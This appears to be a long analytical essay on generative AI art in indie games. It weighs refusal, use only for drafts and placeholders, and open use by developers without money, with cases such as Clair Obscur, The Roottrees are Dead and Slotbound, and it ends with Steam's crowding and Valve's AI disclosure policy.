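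A week before the manifesto, nineteen IGF jurors, including the writer Austin Walker and the game director Sam Barlow, announced that they would not vote for any game made with generative AI. They listed harms to the environment, working artists, users' minds, public information and workers' bargaining power, and wrote that these harms are the same whether a tool generates art or code. *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote'* (Plunkett, 2026) reproduces their statement, which stresses that "we do not speak for IGF as an organization". They also did not speak for the rest of the jury, and the festival's leadership approved the statement's release but did not adopt its position.

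Many people still took it for a ban. Osama Dorias, one of the 19, told Wen that a juror may reject a game over AI just as they may reject one over a huge team or questionable funding. The jurors have also called on the organisers to adopt an anti-AI policy, according to the headline of *We feel responsible to push past defeatism* (Kerr, 2026). The judge who writes Possibility Space estimates that about a third of judges won't consider games made with AI. Developers pay to enter, and most don't know that some judges will rule their games out, so the judge argues that the festival needs a published policy, whichever side it takes.

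### Objections to refusal

Refusing generated art is easier for people who can draw or can pay an artist. When a developer's Steam disclosure called generative AI a necessity, other developers were unconvinced. The headline of GamesRadar+'s *Devs don't buy Steam disclosure claiming gen AI was a necessity* quotes one who replied, "I'm literally unemployed and I still make all of my assets by hand". This shows that a developer can manage without money, but making art by hand still takes skill and time, which a beginner with a full-time job may not have.

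Refusers' better answer is that a developer can choose a style they can manage, as Bithell did with his rectangles, and that being short of money doesn't entitle anyone to other people's unpaid work. That answer would be much weaker against a properly licensed generator. Refusal would then mostly protect artists' income, and some of its cost would fall on developers who earn less than the artists. The jurors express solidarity with people in precarious positions, who they think face the most pressure to abandon their values, but under their pledge the jurors still wouldn't vote for those people's games.

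A total ban also covers trivial uses. The jurors' pledge excludes *Big Walk*, whose developer used AI for under 0.1% of the code, according to LeBlanc's *House House Discloses AI Use For 'Under 0.1%' Of Big Walk's Code* (2026). Robin Ward worked on the remaster of *The Roottrees Are Dead*, which replaced Midjourney pictures with human-made art. He told Wen that the game would still count as an AI game by a strict standard, because the artist used the old pictures as a reference, but he respects that standard. Techdirt's *Game Publisher Bans Working With Devs That Use Any AI* (2026) argues that Hooded Horse should ban only bad uses of AI, though the publisher's contract seems narrower than that title suggests.

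The jurors answer that the harms do not depend on what a tool generates. The kind of harm is the same, but the amount surely differs between a few lines of code and a whole cast of generated characters. Practicality is a better defence of a strict rule. A publisher with dozens of contractors has good reason to prefer "no generated assets", which is easy to explain to a freelancer, over "no harmful generated assets", which could lead to arguments over every icon. Festival jurors need the simpler rule less because they look at one game at a time.

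Also, no one can reliably check whether a developer has complied. The Possibility Space judge, who also helps run a procedural generation event that excludes generative AI, concedes that cheating would be easy. But a written rule shows outsiders what a community stands for, and members can cite it when somebody breaks it. It also makes being found out more damaging, especially for people who care about their standing in that community. Ward thinks *Big Walk*'s developer would probably have avoided AI if it had known that using it would rule out an award.

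However, a rule that can't be verified does mostly catch honest developers. The IGF required entrants to declare every use of AI, and some well-known developers admitted uses that they had not made public. Dorias agrees that the public anger fell unfairly on a single studio. Some developers will hide a small use if declaring it would lose them an award and hiding it carries no penalty. Developers who have done nothing wrong also come under suspicion, as Abandoned Sheep found.

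Finally, ordinary software now includes AI, so it may no longer be possible to make a game without using it at all. The unions' definition partly addresses this problem, because it covers only AI that generates text, pictures, video or music from limited input such as a prompt. That excludes a tool that selects the outline of a coat or sharpens a scan, but it probably includes a button that paints in the missing corner of a background, even if the artist thinks of it as a better eraser. The request to avoid generative AI "as far as possible" and Bender's promise to remove what he finds both allow for such cases. The jurors' phrase "in any capacity" makes no allowance for them, though even a web search for pictures of old innkeepers can now return generated ones.

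## The case for using it only for drafts and placeholders

Some developers use image generators during development but have people make all the art that ships in the game. The solo artist in Washington state works this way, and the position is probably common, since prototyping was among the uses that GDC's respondents were most willing to support. These developers can agree with those who refuse to use the generators that generated art doesn't belong in a finished game, but they accept it for pictures that players never see.

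### Why developers draft with generators

The most obvious reason is speed. Patrice Désilets, who helped create *Assassin's Creed* and later founded Panache Digital Games, says in GamesRadar+'s *With gen AI assets cut from Assassin's Creed creator's new game demo* that AI can give him 75 variations of one thing in seconds, which illustrators never could. A studio that needs an innkeeper can rule out young, bald or armoured versions before an artist starts drawing.

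Quick drafts also make it easier to drop a bad idea. A designer who can't decide whether a game should look like a woodcut or a watercolour can see a tavern in both styles in one afternoon, and loses little time if neither works. Swen Vincke, the head of Larian Studios, which made *Baldur's Gate 3*, also sees value in trying more versions of gameplay. In PC Gamer's *Larian swears off gen AI concept art tools*, he argues that gameplay generally gets better the more versions a team can try, and that generative AI can help it try more.

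Other developers use generated pictures to explain what they want. *Shores of Vaelithar* began as a five-second Midjourney clip that went viral, and its pseudonymous creator, Desimulate, is turning it into a role-playing game with a part-time team of six. In PCGamesN's *A viral AI clip is being transformed into a full-on RPG*, Desimulate describes making "pre-concept" pictures in Midjourney that are just detailed enough to convey a mood. The team's artists then interpret them. The game itself is supposed to contain no generated material, and its Steam page has no AI disclosure because Steam doesn't require developers to disclose pictures that stay inside the studio.

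Placeholder art may determine whether a beginner's project survives. The developer of *Rootless* writes in *The Generative Elephant in the Room*, a post on the game's development blog, that a lack of art was one of the biggest obstacles in earlier projects. The developer now fills the gaps with generated assets, including a creature with upside-down hands, and intends to use human-made art in a polished demo. But the blog's illustrations are also generated, partly to attract players, so some of these placeholders already serve as advertising. The developer says only that they will "likely not" be the final product.

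The main defence of these uses is that the buyer gets the same game they would have got without AI. If an artist paints every portrait that ships, it shouldn't matter that the studio looked at AI images two years earlier.

### *Clair Obscur* and the Indie Game Awards

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, came out in April 2025. Within days, players noticed a pillar covered in posters that looked AI-generated. Sandfall replaced the pictures with custom work within five days, according to GamesBeat. PC Gamer's *Indie Game Awards pulls two awards from Clair Obscur* (2025) reports that the studio's patch notes referred to a "placeholder texture". That summer François Meurisse, a co-founder, told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that Sandfall had used some AI, but not much, and hardly anyone noticed the remark.

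The Indie Game Awards did not allow generative AI even for drafts and placeholders. Their rules, as quoted by The A.V. Club, made games "developed using generative AI" ineligible for nomination. When Sandfall submitted *Clair Obscur*, a representative agreed that the studio hadn't used any. The game won Game of the Year and Debut Game at the ceremony on 18 December 2025. Sandfall confirmed the same day that it had used generated art in production, and on 20 December the organisers withdrew both awards. Game of the Year went to *Blue Prince*, and Debut Game went to *Sorry We're Closed*, whose makers refuse to use generative AI.

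GamesRadar+ reported that the organisers called *Clair Obscur* "a wonderful game" and acknowledged that Sandfall had patched out the textures, but said that the game still broke their rules. Sandfall's director, Guillaume Broche, told a YouTuber, in an interview that GamesRadar+ also covered, that the team had tried the technology in 2022, when it was new, and that "it felt wrong". He said that they had used it to fill in for missing textures and had removed these placeholders as soon as they found them. "Everything in the game is human made," he said, including the concept art. Sandfall told *El País* much the same, and the newspaper updated its article.

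The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. Broche was describing the game as it is now, while the organisers were judging how Sandfall had made it. The game was nominated because the representative's answer was inaccurate, but the rule would have excluded it even if the posters had never shipped and nobody had asked. The rule would also exclude a studio that replaced every placeholder before launch. Broche's account doesn't explain the answer on the form. Perhaps the representative didn't know about a short trial three years earlier, or thought it didn't count.

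*Clair Obscur* is only borderline independent, since it had a publisher and a budget in the millions. It had already won a record number of awards at the larger Game Awards, so it could lose two without much harm. The same loss would hurt a studio of five more, because a Game of the Year award might be the only publicity it ever gets.

### How *The Roottrees are Dead* replaced its pictures

*The Roottrees are Dead* is a detective game in which players fill in a rich family's tree by studying photographs and searching a fictional 1990s internet. Jeremy Johnston built the first version in less than a week in 2023 for a game jam, an event where people make games to a deadline. Castello (2025) reports in *How The Roottrees are Dead ditched AI and became a hit* that a friend generated the pictures in Midjourney from Johnston's prompts. Johnston spent 11 months expanding the game but kept the pictures,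 because he wanted them to look like photographs and couldn't afford to hire models and a photographer. He released the game for free in November 2023 because of the generated art. Donations from more than 10,000 players came to between $2,000 and $3,000.

Critics loved the original version of The Roottrees are Dead, and several put it on their lists of the year's best games. According to *Sprawling detective game The Roottrees are Dead getting newly illustrated Steam release* (Hardt, 2024), players complained mainly about the interface and, more seriously, the generated art. Some pictures had twisted hands, and one girl had a face that Robin Ward, who later led the remake, calls "demonic".

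A less visible mistake did more damage to one player, who gave up on the game because of it. The tutorial shows a photo of three sisters, and players tell two of them apart by noticing that one is wearing plaid. In the blog post *Roottrees, AI, and Perception*, the player describes seeing a shirt with horizontal red and black stripes and spending an hour or two searching for other clues. Everyone else the player asked had seen plaid, and more than 20 testers had apparently let the picture through. Anyone painting that shirt would have had to decide which way the stripes ran, while Johnston only had to look at the picture and find nothing wrong. This can happen with any generated placeholder that contains information, such as a map or a clue, because testers may be responding to details that nobody chose.

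Ward contacted Johnston because he thought the game deserved a bigger audience. They agreed that selling generated art would be unethical, and Steam didn't accept it at the time. Johnston also admits in *The Roottrees are Dead (But For Real This Time)* that some of the pictures distracted from the game. He told a commenter that he knew of no public generator trained on ethically obtained pictures.

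Ward rebuilt the game and hired the illustrator Henning Ludvigsen, who treated the Midjourney pictures as concept sketches and did his own research into the period. Ludvigsen made almost 40 illustrations in nearly a year, or about one every nine days, though he may not have worked on them full time. Castello doesn't give Ludvigsen's fee. Johnston wrote that the donations had helped persuade him that a paid version would be worth the time and money.

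The remake came out on Steam on 15 January 2025, a date Ward announced in *The Roottrees are Dead*, a post on the Godot engine's forum. Castello calls it a critical and commercial success. Ward says the vast majority of players were happy that the AI art was gone, though some preferred the photographic look of the old pictures. The A.V. Club's *One of our favorite games of 2023* (2025) found the new art better for the puzzles too, because relatives now looked alike and players could recognise the same person at different ages. The success can't be credited to the new art alone, since the remake also had a better interface and an extra chapter.

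*The Roottrees are Dead* is the strongest example in favor of generated drafts among these cases, because without them there would have been no first version and no job for Ludvigsen. Ward acknowledges that some people would rather the game didn't exist, and he thinks they are entitled to that opinion. The game's development was also unusual. Johnston published his draft, and thousands of people showed they liked it before anyone had to pay an illustrator. Most developers have to decide whether to pay for art before they know whether anyone will want the game.

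### What Larian said about concept art

Larian is much larger than most self-described independent studios, but no other developer has argued about drafts so publicly. In December 2025, Bloomberg published an interview with Vincke about *Divinity*, the studio's next game. As quoted by PC Gamer, the article said Larian's developers often used AI tools to explore ideas, improve presentations, "develop concept art" and write placeholder text. GameWatcher's *Larian is dropping genAI tools during concept art development* (2026) reports that Vincke also said that month that no generated assets would ship in the game.

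Many players and artists were furious about the concept art. Vincke replied online that Larian was not replacing its concept artists and that Bloomberg had misdescribed their work. "I didn't say we use it to develop concept art," he wrote, as quoted in VGC's *Larian backtracks on AI use for Divinity concept art and writing*. He had said that the studio used AI to explore things, while the artists developed the art. He added that Larian had 72 artists, including 23 concept artists, and was hiring more. According to TweakTown's *Larian boss Swen Vincke responds to gen AI controversy*, he also told IGN that Larian would not cut teams and replace them with AI.

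When Vincke and his colleagues answered questions on Reddit on 9 January 2026, he repeated that *Divinity* would contain no AI-generated art and that AI had not made the studio's concept art. But he said Larian would now "refrain from using gen AI tools during concept art development" because the subject had caused confusion. Windows Central's *Larian CEO Swen Vincke says it isn't using generative AI for Divinity* quotes his explanation that this way "there can be no discussion about the origin of the art".

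Larian therefore changed its practice without conceding that it had done anything wrong. Vincke said, without giving details, that its departments would keep trying generative AI. He also said that if the studio ever used a model to create game assets, it would train that model on data it owned. That is hard to reconcile with his promise about *Divinity* unless he meant later games or assets other than art.

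Vincke's distinction between exploring and developing makes sense inside a studio. An artist may look at thirty generated castles to find out what they don't want, then draw something different, in which case the generator has contributed little. But people outside the studio can't tell whether the artist did that or traced one of them. Larian could easily remove the doubt by giving up the tools, since it had 23 concept artists. Desimulate's team would find that harder because it doesn't have a concept artist yet.

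### How placeholders end up in finished games

Studios much larger than Sandfall have also shipped placeholders. Players found generated paintings in *Crimson Desert* about a day after its launch in March 2026. Engadget's *Crimson Desert developer apologizes and promises to replace AI-generated art* (2026) reports that its developer, Pearl Abyss, apologised on 22 March. VGC's *Crimson Desert developer apologizes for 'accidental' inclusion of AI art* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which the company said it had used AI tools early on to explore "tone and atmosphere" and had always meant to replace the results. It promised to check every asset in the game and admitted that it should have disclosed its use of AI. According to Outlook Respawn, the game's Steam page had no AI disclosure at launch and gained one later. A forgotten placeholder can therefore put a studio in breach of Steam's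 rules without anyone at the studio realising it.

Three months later, Désilets's studio, Panache, released a free prologue to *1666: Amsterdam* on Steam, and players quickly spotted AI-generated pictures. On 9 June, Panache attributed them to "early versions" of some portraits and marketing images and promised human-made replacements. In August, Désilets explained that the team had generated the pictures two or three years earlier and had looked at them for so long that "we didn't even realize it was AI anymore".

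That is believable for a painting on the wall of a virtual room, but less so for the main promotional picture, which somebody had to choose for the announcement. Luke Plunkett, in Aftermath's *1666* (2026), points to its nonsensical buttons and mismatched stitching, and refuses to believe that a whole team of professionals forgot to replace it. Désilets also said there were things "we didn't retouch enough". If so, the studio planned to paint over at least some of the pictures rather than replace them.

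Generated placeholders are easy to forget because they look finished. Everyone who plays the unfinished game can see that a grey square in place of the innkeeper still needs to be replaced, but a decent generated portrait doesn't stand out. Walker (2026), in *1666*, argues that studios have no reason to use AI for prototypes, because scratchy human drawings are more fun and can be spotted and replaced immediately. He is right that they are easy to spot, but a team can't use a scribble to judge whether a lavish painted style suits the game, which is one of the things developers want drafts for.

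A studio can make it harder to leave generated drafts in a released game by accident. It can stamp "TEMP" across each one, keep them in one folder, and set the program that assembles the release version to stop if the game still uses a file from that folder. The folder check wouldn't catch a generated picture already pasted into another image, as may happen with posters on a pillar. To catch those, the studio would need a record of where each texture came from, which Pearl Abyss presumably had to reconstruct after launch.

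It is impossible to say how often studios forget to replace AI-generated placeholders. Players and journalists examine famous games closely, and nobody reports on a studio that replaced all its placeholders in time. Solo developers may be less likely to forget because they generated every placeholder themselves, but one left in a game with few players will probably never make the news.

Defenders can reply that a leftover texture is a small mistake that a patch can fix. Mike Ybarra, a former head of the publisher Blizzard, asked why Pearl Abyss had apologised at all, since AI would soon be in every game. His argument supports using generated art openly, but a studio that promises only human-made art can't call a generated painting harmless, because it told players to expect something else. Plunkett's complaint is mostly about trust. Once he has found one generated picture, he no longer knows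 where else in the game the studio used AI.

### Whether drafts shape the final art

Even if an artist repaints every picture, the draft may have settled much of what it shows. How much depends on how the studio uses the draft. If a designer picks one innkeeper out of 75 and asks an artist to paint the same man properly, his pose, coat and the light from the fireplace are already fixed. The generator has then made most of the decisions that, according to the refusers, give drawing its value. If the artist gets only a picture of a dim, cluttered tavern and the words "this sort of mood", the artist still makes nearly all of those decisions.

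Ludvigsen's work was somewhere in between. He had the old pictures in front of him, but he also did his own research, and his characters look more consistent than Midjourney's. Both versions of each photo also had to include certain details for the puzzles, so we can't tell how much he took from the generator by comparing them.

Artists have always worked from photographs and other people's paintings, and writers routinely paste web images into design documents without permission. Defenders can fairly ask why a generated reference is worse. One difference is that a found photo rarely matches the brief, so an artist drawing an innkeeper takes the apron from one picture and the beard from another, then has to invent the rest. A generator supplies a complete innkeeper that fits the brief, which is convenient but leaves the artist less to invent.

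Keeping the pictures out of the game doesn't address the objection to how companies got their training material. A studio pays the same subscription whether it ships its Midjourney pictures or deletes them. Vincke's promise to be certain of the training data and its creators' consent covers only creative assets that end up in a game, not drafts. Developers who believe the companies took artists' work unfairly need another reason to think drafting is acceptable. Johnston's reason, for his free version, was that he wasn't selling the pictures, but most studios draft for games they intend to sell.

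### Whether concept artists lose work

Concept art is paid work, and some artists do nothing else, so a game can ship with entirely human-made art and still provide less paid work than it would have before image generators. Ludvigsen told Castello that his peers in illustration, particularly concept artists, were getting less work because companies "kind of skip that step now". This is one person's account of his own trade, but it describes what would happen if studios drafted with generators and paid people only for the final version.

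Larian replied that it employed 23 concept artists and wanted more. That is good evidence that it wasn't dismissing them to make room for AI. It is weaker evidence about how the tools affected the amount of work for artists, because a studio making its most ambitious game would be hiring anyway, and nobody knows how many people it would have hired without them. Freelancers could also lose work without any change in headcount. If a studio used to pay a freelancer for a dozen sketches of an innkeeper and now generates the first ten, the freelancer earns a sixth as much from the sketches, even if the same person still paints the final portrait.

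Desimulate replies that the team will soon outgrow Midjourney and need a real concept artist. This is a reasonable hope more than a plan, since the team is still looking for funding. Very small teams often have nobody to draw concept art and no money to hire anyone, so a generated draft mostly replaces a verbal description or a bad sketch by the programmer. The objection is much stronger against Panache, which had over a dozen artists when it released the prologue.

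## The case for open use by developers who cannot pay for art

Some developers sell games with generated art and disclose it. The strongest defence of this comes from those with no money for an artist, no training in drawing and no colleague who can help. They argue that an image generator lets them finish games that would otherwise not exist, so no artist loses a commission. A reader commenting on GamingOnLinux's *Bosslords and Architect of Ruin from Hooded Horse look great* (2026) wrote that for a solo developer, generating some assets "can mean your project is now feasible".

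A warehouse worker who learned to program in the evenings might write a mystery game set in an inn. The game would need forty portraits, and the developer can't paint. Spending several months' savings on commissions would be a bad bet, since fragwyz estimates that the median Steam game with any reviews earns about $300. With a generator, the developer could finish the game, and perhaps a few hundred people would enjoy it. No illustrator would be worse off, because the developer was never going to hire one. If the game did well, there might be money for an illustrator later, as there was with *The Roottrees are Dead*.

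Whether an artist loses work depends on what the developer would have done without the generator. A developer who would have given up takes no work from anyone, but one who would have bought an asset pack or paid a freelancer for the capsule takes a little. Nobody has measured how common each case is, and measuring it would be hard because developers can only guess what they would have done. The objection about consent also still applies, however little money the developer has.

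### What "democratization" can mean

Supporters often say that generative AI "democratizes" game development. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) separates this idea into seven claims and identifies which ones its evidence supports. The paper is mostly about planning a game, so the last column below adds what is known about art or about Steam as a whole.

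| Claim | Finding of Madanamootoo and Alla | Art and Steam |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Measured, for production plans only | A generated picture costs much less than a commission |
| Less skill needed | Partly supported, since judging a plan still takes expertise | Judging a picture takes care too, as the striped shirt in *Roottrees* showed |
| More games | Observed, but not attributed to AI | Most of the growth on Steam is in disclosed games |
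| More studios | Not measured | Valve reports many new developers but gives no number |
| More countries and income levels | Argued, not measured | No figures |
| A wider range of games | Not demonstrated, and possibly the reverse | No figures |
| More commercial success | Evidence against | A few hits among many games that barely sell |

Madanamootoo co-founded Gamers Home, an AI platform that turns a short description of a game into a production plan listing the tasks and the skills and tools they require. Each plan took 5.1 minutes on average and cost between $0.27 and $0.58, according to the platform's own records. Madanamootoo and Alla compare this with one or two weeks of a human producer's work, at $2,400 to $4,800, which is several thousand times more expensive.

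That figure can't be used for art, because a plan may call for forty portraits but someone or something still has to make them. Madanamootoo and Alla stress this limit themselves, and they haven't compared the quality of the generated plans with a producer's. They are also open about their conflict of interest and report findings that hurt their case, which most companies don't do when they write about their products.

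Their claim about poorer countries is plausible. Madanamootoo built games in Mauritius, where local revenue could not support a producer at Californian rates, and the same reasoning applies to illustration. But artists in poorer countries also sell illustrations abroad. If a developer in Ohio generates a portrait they would otherwise have commissioned from someone in Manila, the poorer country loses that income.

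There is strong evidence that a new game is unlikely to succeed commercially. According to Madanamootoo and Alla, Steam releases rose from 9,654 in 2020 to over 20,000 in 2025, but only about 300 games grossed more than $1 million. They estimate that roughly 0.5% to 1.5% of games become commercially viable, and they argue that the typical result may get worse as more people enter the market. A beginner who expects an income should take these odds seriously, but they matter much less to the warehouse worker, who mainly wanted to finish the mystery.

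### *Slotbound*

One beginner did earn an income with *Slotbound*, a game in which players match symbols on a slot machine to summon soldiers who fight waves of enemies. It is the first game by a solo developer who goes by Optima Arch. *Slotbound Sold 200,000 Copies on Steam in Its First Week* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the game came out on 12 November 2026 at $9.99.

According to GamesRadar+'s *A solo developer's first game made $1.3 million on Steam*, the game sold more than 200,000 copies in six days and grossed nearly $1.33 million in its first week. Valve's 30% cut leaves the developer at most about $930,000 before refunds and taxes. In that week, the game passed a mark that only around one release in seventy reached in 2025.

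Reports differ on how long Slotbound took to make. *『スロットバウンド* (もぐ水, 2026), an article on GameBusiness.jp, says that Optima Arch had almost no development experience and worked for about eight months with AI coding tools. Optima Arch wrote on 20 November that work had begun just over a year earlier. Both can be true if the eight months ended with the free demo, which came out on 10 July. PlayGround.ru's *Разработчик без опыта в геймдеве создал на ИИ успешный азартный рогалик Slotbound*, an article about the demo, also gives eight months.

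#### How much of it was art

Berlik (2026) writes in *Stworzył swoją pierwszą grę z pomocą AI i osiągnął ogromny sukces* that Optima Arch used AI mainly to program *Slotbound*, but also for visual elements and promotional material. The developer personally designed the rules, tested the game, fixed bugs, balanced the difficulty, and checked and refined everything the AI produced. Berlik doesn't say how much of the art and promotional material was generated. Optima Arch had been open about using AI since at least July, when a Reddit post called *Slotbound* an "AI-assisted game".

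This makes *Slotbound* a much better example for AI-written code than for generated art. Before coding tools improved, someone who couldn't program had few ways to make a game like this, but someone who couldn't draw could already buy an art pack of archers and monsters. Without an image generator, Optima Arch might well have released the same game with bought art, and some artists would have earned a little from it.

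A game with entirely generated art would be a better test. *Codex Mortis* is one, according to PC Gamer's *This roguelite claims to have the dubious honor*. Its developer made it in three months, using ChatGPT for the pictures and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for the code. Claude Code also wrote a shader, a small program for the graphics card, that moves the flat pictures, so the developer didn't have to generate consistent animation frames. But PC Gamer found only a demo on Steam, so the game had no sales to compare with *Slotbound*'s.

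#### What players thought of it, and where they live

GamesRadar+ reported on 24 November that 91% of *Slotbound*'s Steam reviews recommended it. Two days earlier, Stewart had reported 78% of 1,832 reviews. The share is unlikely to have risen that far in two days. Steam can show visitors a separate score for reviews in their own language once a game has enough of them, so 91% may be the score for English reviews and 78% the score for all reviews. Either way, most reviewers recommended the game, but 78% is the safer figure for players as a whole.

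The early complaints were probably more about difficulty than art. 2game.info's *Slotboundの同接が2万人超え スロットで兵を呼ぶソロ開発の新作* (2026) reports that the daily rate fell from 87% on 13 November to 72% two days later. Over those days Optima Arch released a series of updates, most of which made the game easier or fixed bugs. もぐ水 credits the game's popularity to the fun of building a team by trial and error, which is unrelated to its art.

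The press coverage gives no sales by country, but most of the early audience probably lived in East Asia, judging by when people played. 2game.info found 21,384 people in the game at around 10 p.m. Japanese time on Monday 16 November. The lowest point that day was 4,744, at around 8 a.m. in Japan, which was 6 p.m. on Sunday in New York. If most players had been American, a Sunday evening would have been one of the busiest times.

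The revenue points in the same direction. It was at most about $6.65 per copy, while an American buyer would have paid $8.99 with the 10% launch discount. Many Steam games are cheaper in China and other countries with lower average incomes, so Chinese players may have bought a large share of the copies. One of the first updates also fixed a bug that started the game in English on Japanese and Chinese computers. This evidence is too imprecise to rank countries, but *Slotbound*'s success is weaker evidence about American and European players than its sales suggest.

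#### What one hit can show

*Slotbound* disproves the claim that players won't buy a game whose developer admits to using generative AI. It also shows that a person with almost no experience can now make a game that 200,000 people want. Both points support the access argument, and one example is enough to establish them.

*Slotbound*'s success doesn't show how a beginner who tries the same thing is likely to do. News sites wrote about the game because it sold, which makes it unusual among games that disclose AI use. fragwyz estimates that the top 1% of Steam games take about 94% of revenue, and that the two best-selling disclosed games often bring in 45% to 79% of what all disclosed games earn in a quarter. One hit can therefore sharply raise the total for disclosed games while the typical game earns no more than before. No one knows whether *Slotbound* would have sold more with art by a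 human illustrator.

### Developers who manage without a generator

Other developers with no money often reject the argument. In July 2026, the solo maker of *Bahast*, an action role-playing game, wrote in the game's AI disclosure that it was "nearly impossible to put out this game in a meaningful time frame" without AI, and promised to use less of it if the game earned enough. GamesRadar+ collected replies, including the one from the unemployed developer who makes every asset by hand. The animator Aura Triolo summed up the promise as "If you pay me maybe I'll use LESS AI". David Lindsey Pittman of Minor Key Games, another tiny studio, said that developers who had made games without AI did not accept working alone as an excuse.

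These replies don't show that everyone can manage without a generator, because the people who gave up have no finished game to cite. But according to *Bahast*'s disclosure, working without one would have taken too long and left the developer unable to respond to players' feedback, which isn't quite a claim that the game would never have existed. Three years of evenings may be enough to make a beginner quit, so the delay can matter a great deal, though it is only an inconvenience for someone who would have finished anyway.

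Triolo's joke also exposes a weakness in the promise, which is that the developer decides when the game has earned enough. The access argument is stricter. It justifies generated art on the grounds that the developer can't pay for anything else, so it no longer applies once the developer can. After a first week like *Slotbound*'s, a developer can easily afford an illustrator for the next update and would need a different argument to keep using a generator.

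### More games for the same players

Even if no artist loses a commission, each new game competes with the others for attention. fragwyz found that games disclosing generative AI use account for 60% to 90% of the growth in monthly Steam releases, depending on the months compared. Releases of these games rose from about 13 a month before Valve's disclosure rule to about 530 in the most recent part of the census. Releases of games without a disclosure rose far less, from about 1,030 a month to 1,320.

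This doesn't mean that AI caused 60% to 90% of the growth. If a developer generates one icon for a game they would have released anyway, the game moves from the other group to the disclosed group, but AI hasn't added a game to Steam. This is presumably part of why Madanamootoo and Alla decline to attribute the extra games to AI.

Defenders of open use argue that generators let developers make games that would otherwise not exist, but the more developers this is true of, the harder it becomes for each of them to find players. Games that would have come out anyway don't add to the competition, but in those cases the generator has probably replaced an asset pack or a freelancer.

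Crowding probably does the most harm in the first days after launch. Steam shows every new game to a small audience and then favours the ones that sell. Popa (2026) reports 3,765 releases for October 2026 and about 2,000 for the previous October in *Valve cancels February’s Steam Next Fest as game reviews take 12 days*. If players looked at the same number of new games in both months, the average game got roughly half as many looks. Most of the added games sell too little to take many buyers from other games. But they take up some of the early looks, and a good game that gets too few may never reach the people who would have liked it.

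### Why Valve cancelled a Next Fest

On 30 November 2026, Valve cancelled the February 2027 edition of Steam Next Fest, its demo event. Aurum (2026) reports in *Steam Next Fest February 2027 Cancelled by Valve* that the event was due to run from 22 February to 1 March and that developers had already begun to register. Valve plans no replacement and hopes to hold the June edition as usual.

Plunkett (2026) reports in *Valve Cancels February's Steam Next Fest, Citing Submission Delays And Discoverability Issues* that Valve blamed long delays in its pre-release checks on a "substantial increase in games and their associated content". The delays got worse before each Next Fest because so many developers submitted demos at once. Valve also said that it had to rework the event to cope with the number of participants, and that a "significant influx" of new developers were waiting longer than usual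 for account approval. This influx is the best public sign that more people are trying to sell games, and not only that the same people are releasing more of them, though some may have opened more than one account.

Valve's statement does not mention AI. Hunt (2026), in *I don't blame Valve for cancelling February's Next Fest*, accuses the company of pretending that a flood of AI games isn't the reason for the cancellation. The entry counts only partly support him, because demos without an AI disclosure made up slightly more than half of the increase between February and October. Inquisitr's *Valve cancels February Steam Next Fest after entries climb to 7,240 games* (2026) gives 3,536 entries for February 2026. At the 21.2% disclosure rate GameDiscoverCo found for that event, about 750 had a disclosure and 2,790 did not. In October, GameDiscoverCo counted 2,498 with a disclosure and 4,719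 without.

Developers may still have used AI to make many of those games, since they don't have to disclose code that AI wrote. If so, Hunt is largely right about AI, but image generators are only part of the cause. A rule against generated art wouldn't stop beginners from using AI coding tools to make just as many games with bought or very simple art.

The cancellation hurts developers with little money the most, since they can't make up for it with advertising. Heather Flowers, who made *Unfair Flips*, told Inquisitr that a decent game entering a Next Fest with 1,000 wishlists could gain about 500 more. Adam Lieb, head of the marketing company Gamesight, called the event one of the few free sources of wishlists that lead to sales. Many people who can't afford an illustrator depend on this free attention. Generators help them finish a game, but they still need players to notice it among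 thousands of others.

### Whether crowding is a reason to object

The reply with the longest history is that game development has become easier before. Madanamootoo and Alla describe two earlier waves. Between about 2008 and 2012, digital stores let teams of one to three people sell games such as *Braid* without a publisher. Free or cheap engines followed, and in 2017 Valve replaced its selection process with the $100 fee. Each change brought in more games, and few people would now want to go back. Someone who thinks Unity was right to offer a free version can't object to generators just because they let in more beginners.

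The comparison with free engines is fair about crowding, but it leaves out where the art comes from. Free engines didn't use artists' pictures, and developers who used them still had to draw, buy or commission their own. This also slowed them down, so Steam could absorb the increase in releases more easily. Steam releases took about five years to double after 2020, whereas Next Fest demos doubled in eight months.

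Another reply is that Valve should solve the problem, since it runs the store. Popa reports that Valve is hiring more people to check games and building new tools for them. It also plans more personal recommendations and an element of chance, so that new games get a better start. Developers must now run a game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it, because Valve sometimes receives versions that nobody has run that way. This is a good rule because an honest beginner can easily follow it. The $2,500 listing fee that Rose and Ismail discussed would reduce the number of games more, but it would also shut out the warehouse worker.

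Plunkett doubts that any of this will be enough, because there are "simply too many games" for the players, the shop and people's free time. He is right that better recommendations can't give people more free time, but they could change which games people spend it on, and most of the new games would need very little of it.

Developers who only want to make their game available don't need Steam. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which hosted over a million products by November 2024, according to Madanamootoo and Alla. A free game there can use generated portraits without taking up space in Steam's queue of new releases. Developers who hope to earn a living have fewer options, because most people who buy PC games are on Steam.

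## Whether stores should tell buyers about AI use

Since January 2024, Valve has required developers to declare AI-generated art in games they sell on Steam. A few months earlier, it had been rejecting such games. Most other large stores let developers decide what to tell buyers, and the head of one rival store thinks Valve should too.

### How Valve moved from refusal to disclosure

In June 2023 an anonymous developer wrote on Reddit that Valve had rejected a game containing a few obviously generated assets. GameFromScratch, a site about game development, reproduces the emails. Valve wrote that it was unclear who legally owned such art, and that it couldn't release the game unless the developer confirmed that they owned the rights to everything in the generator's training data. Nobody using a tool like Midjourney could have confirmed that. Valve gave the developer one chance to remove the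 pictures, but the developer touched them up by hand instead. Valve then rejected the game again and offered to refund the listing fee.

Valve didn't confirm the story, but what it told journalists matched the emails. PC Gamer's *Valve is scrutinizing games with AI assets on Steam* quotes Valve's explanation that its checks reflected copyright law and were "not an added layer of our opinion". The developer had seen other games on Steam that openly mentioned AI, so Valve wasn't applying this standard consistently.

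In January 2024 Valve announced a new AI policy that would let the company "release the vast majority of games that use it", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*. Developers now had to describe their use of AI in the content survey, a form they fill out before Valve checks a game. Valve distinguished pre-generated content, such as an innkeeper's portrait made before release, from live-generated content, which the game produces during play. Developers of games with live-generated content also had to explain how they prevent illegal content.

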